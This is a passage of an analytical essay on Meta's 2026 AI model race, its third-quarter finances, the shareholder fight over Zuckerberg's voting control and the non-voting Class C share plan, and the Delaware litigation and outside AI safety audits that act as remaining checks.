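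Meta soon fell further behind the leading models. Later in October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, although nobody outside Google could use it yet (Mowshowitz, *AI #192*, 2026). By 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was three points behind Fable on the index (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). In November Meta released Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive work. Meta reports in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that Muse Ember matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, based on estimated prices.

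In a year and a half, Meta went from the failure of Llama 4 to a model two points behind the best on the index at the time. Zuckerberg deserves credit for that. But by December, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had newer and stronger models, and Meta has not yet shown that it can lead.

### The third quarter of 2026

In Meta's latest results, third-quarter revenue rose 26 percent but operating profit fell 37 percent, partly because of a large legal charge. The table combines figures from Meta (2026) and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and its last column excludes that charge.

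| July to September ($ billion) | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without the legal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.24 | 64.60 | 64.60 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.71 | 51.61 | 41.72 |
| Operating profit | 20.54 | 12.99 | 22.88 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Capital expenditure | 19.37 | 34.91 | |
| Free cash flow | 10.63 | −2.12 | |

Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, halved, falling by 20 percentage points. A $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health caused about 15 points of the fall, so critics who blame AI are mostly wrong. Without the charge, operating profit would have grown by 11%, but the margin would still have fallen by about five points because other costs rose 36% while revenue rose 26%.

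Meta's free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion, far more than cash from operations did. Adding capital expenditure back to free cash flow shows that operations brought in $32.8 billion, up from $30.0 billion a year earlier. Gerut reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026) that Meta had already decided in late 2025 that it needed outside capital.

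The profit figures also include only the first part of the cost. Unlike most Reality Labs spending, the cost of a data centre is deducted from profit gradually, over the years it is in use. If Meta wrote off the quarter's $34.9 billion evenly over seven years, its profit would be about $5 billion a year lower until 2033. In 2026 as a whole, Meta plans to spend about four times the quarter's total, which is more than Reality Labs has lost since 2020.

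So far Meta has little revenue that clearly comes from the new models. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse personal agent in its first month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used one on a given day. Meta has not disclosed whether Muse earns anything on its own. In offline tests, Muse models analysed posts and advertisements better than Meta's older systems, at less than a fifth of the cost per item, but Meta has not said whether it has made those savings in practice.

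Supporters point to advertising instead, since better AI helps Meta choose what people see. This is plausible, and Zuckerberg told shareholders in May that improvements to the existing business were the main return so far. But revenue also grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025, before Meta Superintelligence Labs had released a model. The growth is good evidence that AI helps Meta sell advertising, but it doesn't yet show that the extra billions for superintelligence have added anything. This is hard to check because Meta publishes separate results for Reality Labs but not for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

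Investors nevertheless seemed more patient than a year earlier. The shares rose by as much as 7% after the results (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026). Before the results, Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would earn them returns (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

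### Whether the spending needed a controlling founder

Companies without a controlling founder are not spending much less than Meta, which suggests that ordinary shareholders would not stop a bet like this. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, holds less than a tenth of its votes, yet in February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital expenditure for the year. Its shares fell the next day. Microsoft, where every share has one vote, spent $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025, a rate of $150 billion a year. It had spent $34.9 billion the quarter before, so it reached Meta's latest level a year before Meta did.

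Alphabet, Google's parent company, does have founder control: Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes, though neither is chief executive. In February Alphabet forecast spending of $175–185 billion for 2026, which is between Amazon's figure and Microsoft's rate, so founder control makes no visible difference among the three. Sundar Pichai, the hired manager who runs Alphabet, made the same argument as Zuckerberg in July 2024, when he told investors that investing too little in AI was a dramatically greater risk than investing too much.

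Meta's AI spending has roughly kept pace with the rest of the industry's. Otto expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, while Meta's went from about $72 billion to about $140 billion, or about 18% of the total in both years. This differs from the metaverse, where Zuckerberg used his votes to keep spending on something that investors wanted him to shrink.

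There is still a good argument that control mattered. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, so their investors can see customers' orders, and the three can sell spare capacity. Meta has no such business. Zuckerberg said in May that a cloud service was "definitely on the table", but that Meta believed it could use all the capacity it was building. Meta also spends more relative to its size. The $34.9 billion was 54% of its quarterly revenue, compared with about 45% for Microsoft when it spent the same amount. A hired chief executive with Llama 4 and the Reality Labs losses on their record might well have had to spend somewhat less, or to open a cloud service first, though it is hard to believe that a board would have kept them out of the race.

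## 2026: new shares to pay for AI while Zuckerberg keeps his majority

At Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026, shareholders voted on whether every share should carry one vote. NorthStar Asset Management, which had filed the proposal for 12 years in a row, asked the board to phase out the ten-vote rights of Class B shares within seven years or another period the board could justify. The board could have declined the request even if shareholders had approved it.

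### The board's defence and NorthStar's rebuttal

The board gave its fullest recent defence of the share structure in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). It said that it regularly reviews the structure, that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that independent directors look after other shareholders' interests. It saw no need for a change "at this time".

The board offered little evidence on long-term focus. It cited "various studies" in which companies with several share classes perform no worse than others, but did not name the studies. It also did not name an investment that Meta would have abandoned under equal voting.

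NorthStar replied that Meta has neglected long-term risks that its own staff and outsiders had pointed out. It cited two jury verdicts from March 2026, $375 million in New Mexico over harm to children and $6 million in Los Angeles over social media addiction. This is a good answer to the board, because a company that thinks decades ahead should also notice harms that take years to reach a court. It is a weaker argument against ten-vote shares, because NorthStar compares Meta with the tobacco companies, and Philip Morris resisted reform for decades with one vote per share.

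On oversight, the board pointed out that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under Nasdaq's rules, that only independent directors sit on its committees, and that they meet without management at each regular board meeting. NorthStar answered that directors keep their seats only while Zuckerberg supports them. Both are right, because Nasdaq's definition of independence concerns a director's ties to the company, not who can remove that director.

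### How outside shareholders voted

Meta does not publish results by share class, so anyone who wants to know what outside shareholders think has to estimate it. The usual method is to assume that Zuckerberg cast all his votes as the board recommended, and subtract them. He had 3.419 billion votes in April. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the meeting gives 1.313 billion votes for equal voting rights and 3.648 billion against. Without Zuckerberg, only 0.229 billion remain against, so

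outside support = 1.313 / (1.313 + 0.229) = 85%

This leaves out abstentions and votes that nobody cast. If they all count as opposition, support is still about 60%.

NorthStar estimates outside support for the same proposal in 2025 at 88%. Illinois state treasurer Frerichs (2026), in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, estimates 82.4%, assuming Zuckerberg voted as the board recommended. Frerichs also asked Meta to publish vote results by share class, which would make such estimates unnecessary. That proposal also failed, with about 65% outside support by the same method.

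At the same meeting, about 79% of outside votes supported Zuckerberg as a director. Most outside shareholders apparently want him to run Meta and also want to be able to stop him. But they could not remove even one of his fellow directors. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat although about 55% of outside votes went against him.

### The plan for non-voting shares

Also in May, Meta's managers showed the board forecasts in which the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reports that Zuckerberg told a special committee of independent directors he would not support a significant share sale that reduced his voting power. The board had appointed the committee to negotiate for the company because Zuckerberg had a personal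 interest in the outcome.

The two sides settled on non-voting Class C shares. Under the plan in Meta's *Information Statement* (2026), shareholders would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they held, once a new charter took effect on 19 January 2027. Meta could then sell more Class C shares without changing anyone's voting power.

The distribution itself would not make anyone richer. Someone with one Class A share would end up with one Class A and one Class C share, each worth about half the old price. But shareholders could then sell their non-voting Class C shares and keep all their votes, as under the abandoned 2016 plan. This matters a great deal to Zuckerberg but little to the shareholders he outvotes anyway. A founder who held only ten-vote shares could keep a majority with as little as 4.5% of the equity, compared with 3% under the 2016 plan.

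The talks took eight months and 33 committee meetings, so they began around February. When the board told shareholders in April that NorthStar's proposed change to the capital structure was unnecessary, the committee was already negotiating a different one. The board did not mention the talks in its reply to NorthStar.

The talks also covered Zuckerberg's taxes. California was about to vote on a tax on billionaires, which Barrett (2026), in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta’s board to stay in California*, identifies as Proposition 40. Gerut reports that Zuckerberg told directors he might leave the state, and that he had planned to put his home up for sale. Class C shares would give him shares he could sell if he had to pay the tax. Meta pays him a $1 salary and gives him no stock awards, and it argued that the tax would leave him "paying to serve", according to Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg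 would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*.

Zuckerberg rejected sunset terms during the talks, and the committee discussed resigning. That suggests real bargaining, but he had the votes to replace any director who left. The committee's leverage probably came from the courts, where a plan without independent approval would have been much harder to defend.

The board approved the plan on 19 October after the committee unanimously recommended it. The next day seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved it in writing. Meta needed no other shareholder approval and held no meeting, so unlike in 2016, outside shareholders could not vote against the plan.

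### What Zuckerberg may sell

Zuckerberg would receive about 341 million Class C shares. Press accounts differ on when he could sell them, but Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) on his agreement with the company sets out the terms:

- He may sell 20% of them, about 68 million shares, freely.
- The other 80% are "stapled" to his voting shares. For each one he sells, he must also sell a Class A or Class B share, or convert a Class B share to Class A, within two business days of the sale's settlement.
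- At the end of each full quarter that he works full-time as an executive or as executive chair, the agreement frees another 2.5% of the original total from this condition.

At 2.5% a quarter, releasing the whole 80% takes 32 quarters, or eight years. He can leave at any time without forfeiting any shares, although this schedule led to reports that he must stay for eight years. The releases stop while he is away, and the quarters he has to serve need not be consecutive.

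The stapling does restrict Zuckerberg, who at first can't sell most of his new shares without giving up votes. But the restriction eases only while he stays in charge, and after eight years of service he could sell every Class C share from the distribution and keep all his votes. This gives him an incentive to stay, which will appeal to shareholders who want him to and concern those who worry about entrenchment. Meta may also distribute more Class C shares later if its stock reaches what it calls "extraordinary stock price targets" and meets other conditions.

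### Whether paying for AI threatened his majority

The holding companies' 315.8 million Class B shares carry 3.16 billion votes. Since that is 56.1% of the total, there are about 5.63 billion votes in all. Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of them, or 3.41 billion. If Meta issues *N* billion new Class A shares,

his voting power = 3.41 / (5.63 + *N*)

This reaches one half when *N* is 1.19. At $580.60 a share, Meta could therefore raise about $690 billion before Zuckerberg lost his majority, close to the $700 billion that Gerut reports from Meta's filing.

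| Raised by selling Class A shares ($ billion) | New shares (million) | Zuckerberg's voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.6% |
| 97.5 | 168 | 58.8% |
| 300 | 517 | 55.5% |
| 500 | 861 | 52.6% |
| 690 | 1,190 | 50.0% |

The table includes the second row because Meta launched an offering of Class A shares on 26 October, six days after Zuckerberg's companies approved the new class. Meta announced that month that it would raise $97.5 billion in equity, according to 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026). If Meta raised all of it by selling Class A shares at $580.60, Zuckerberg would lose less than two percentage points of the vote. Meta could therefore begin paying for AI with ordinary voting shares while he kept a comfortable majority.

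The calculation depends on the share price. If the price halved, issuing $345 billion of new shares would be enough to end his majority, and the price might well fall that far if investors lost faith in the AI spending. Meta would then need money most when raising it would dilute his voting power the most. Anyone who thinks his control is essential to the project has a reasonable case for acting early.

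Zuckerberg's own sales threaten his majority much more immediately than new shares do. A new Class A share adds one vote to the total, whereas he gives up ten votes whenever he sells a Class B share. He could sell about 108 million shares, worth $63 billion, before his share of the votes fell to half. If Meta had already raised $300 billion by selling Class A shares, that limit would be about $36 billion. His whole stake is worth nearly $200 billion, and he has promised to give away 99% of his shares during his life.

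The new plan would let Zuckerberg sell about $20 billion more without giving up any votes, if Class A and Class C shares trade at the same price. That amount would grow by about $2.5 billion for each quarter he stayed.

Issuing new shares to fund AI would therefore not have threatened Zuckerberg's majority soon on its own, though it could have over many years or in combination with his own share sales. When he defended founder control in 2015, he described investors who cut long-term projects short, but in 2026 Meta wanted more money from investors and Zuckerberg was the one restricting how it could raise it.

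### The board's reasons and the shareholders' lawsuit

The board's main reason for the plan was to raise money quickly. The special committee noted that Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were also raising large sums for AI, and it wanted Meta to secure capital "before competitors saturate various funding options", though it acknowledged that Meta had enough money for its current needs. The board also wanted non-voting stock for paying employees and buying companies. Its reason for giving Class C shares to everyone was sensible, since a new class with few owners would trade thinly and probably sell at a discount, making it a poor way to raise money. The board also argued that Zuckerberg's large holding already ties his interests to those of other shareholders, which saves Meta the cost of paying him.

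Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. They say the plan would let him sell billions of dollars' worth of shares while cementing his control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control," they wrote, as Dina (2026) reports in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*. They argue that ordinary shareholders gain no influence in return and had no vote on the change. They also accuse the directors of breaching their duties and the committee of failing to examine the plan properly. They value the Class C shares he could sell immediately at about $23.8 billion, 金融界 reports. At $580.60 a share, those shares would be worth closer to $20 billion.

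The plaintiffs have the stronger argument about urgency, since Meta could raise several hundred billion dollars without the new class. Meta can point to the stapling, which the 2016 plan lacked, as a sign that the committee won a concession. The committee's conduct may decide the case. Under a 2025 change to Delaware law, approval by independent directors can protect most deals with a controlling shareholder from a full fairness review, if those directors had the power to refuse and acted in good faith and without gross negligence.

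The same court had recently blocked a stock restructuring at Cloudflare, an internet services company, that was designed to preserve its founders' control. The ruling is encouraging for Meta's shareholders, but it may be overturned. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the court has cleared the way for Cloudflare to seek an immediate review. How much the ruling helps Meta's shareholders also depends on how closely Meta's plan, and its directors' work in approving it, resemble Cloudflare's.

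In early November the court refused Meta's request for a full trial before 19 January and scheduled an early January hearing on a preliminary injunction, a temporary block, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Reports of that hearing are now out of date, because Meta then agreed not to issue the shares during the case, which removed the urgent need for a block. Scott (2026) reports that the court has combined ten lawsuits into one, with a trial in April 2027. Meta has said it will "vigorously defend" the plan.

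### The checks that remain

Investors have more influence over Meta than they did in 2022, even without more votes. Meta paid for the metaverse out of its own cash, so shareholders who disliked the project could only complain or sell. Now that capital expenditure exceeds the cash from its operations, Meta needs people to buy new shares or lend it money, and they can refuse or ask for better terms. This protects shareholders' money but does little for AI safety, because an investor who expects superintelligence to be enormously profitable may well want Meta to move faster.

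The April trial is also about money and votes. The judge will decide whether directors treated shareholders properly, not whether Meta's models are safe. Other lawsuits do protect the public, as the one behind the New Mexico verdict did, but usually after the harm has happened. That is a serious limitation if the worry is an irreversible mistake with a very capable AI system.

Meta's staff can act earlier. Researchers who distrust a project can leave, and Meta has paid a great deal to recruit them. They may also be the first to know that a model is dangerous, but they can't count on the company to pass on what they find. NorthStar cites a former Meta researcher who testified that the legal team told staff to withhold or delete research showing harm to children.

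Outside auditors are the only one of these checks designed specifically for AI safety. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Meta and five other companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who found a dangerous model at Meta might still have to persuade Zuckerberg not to release it.
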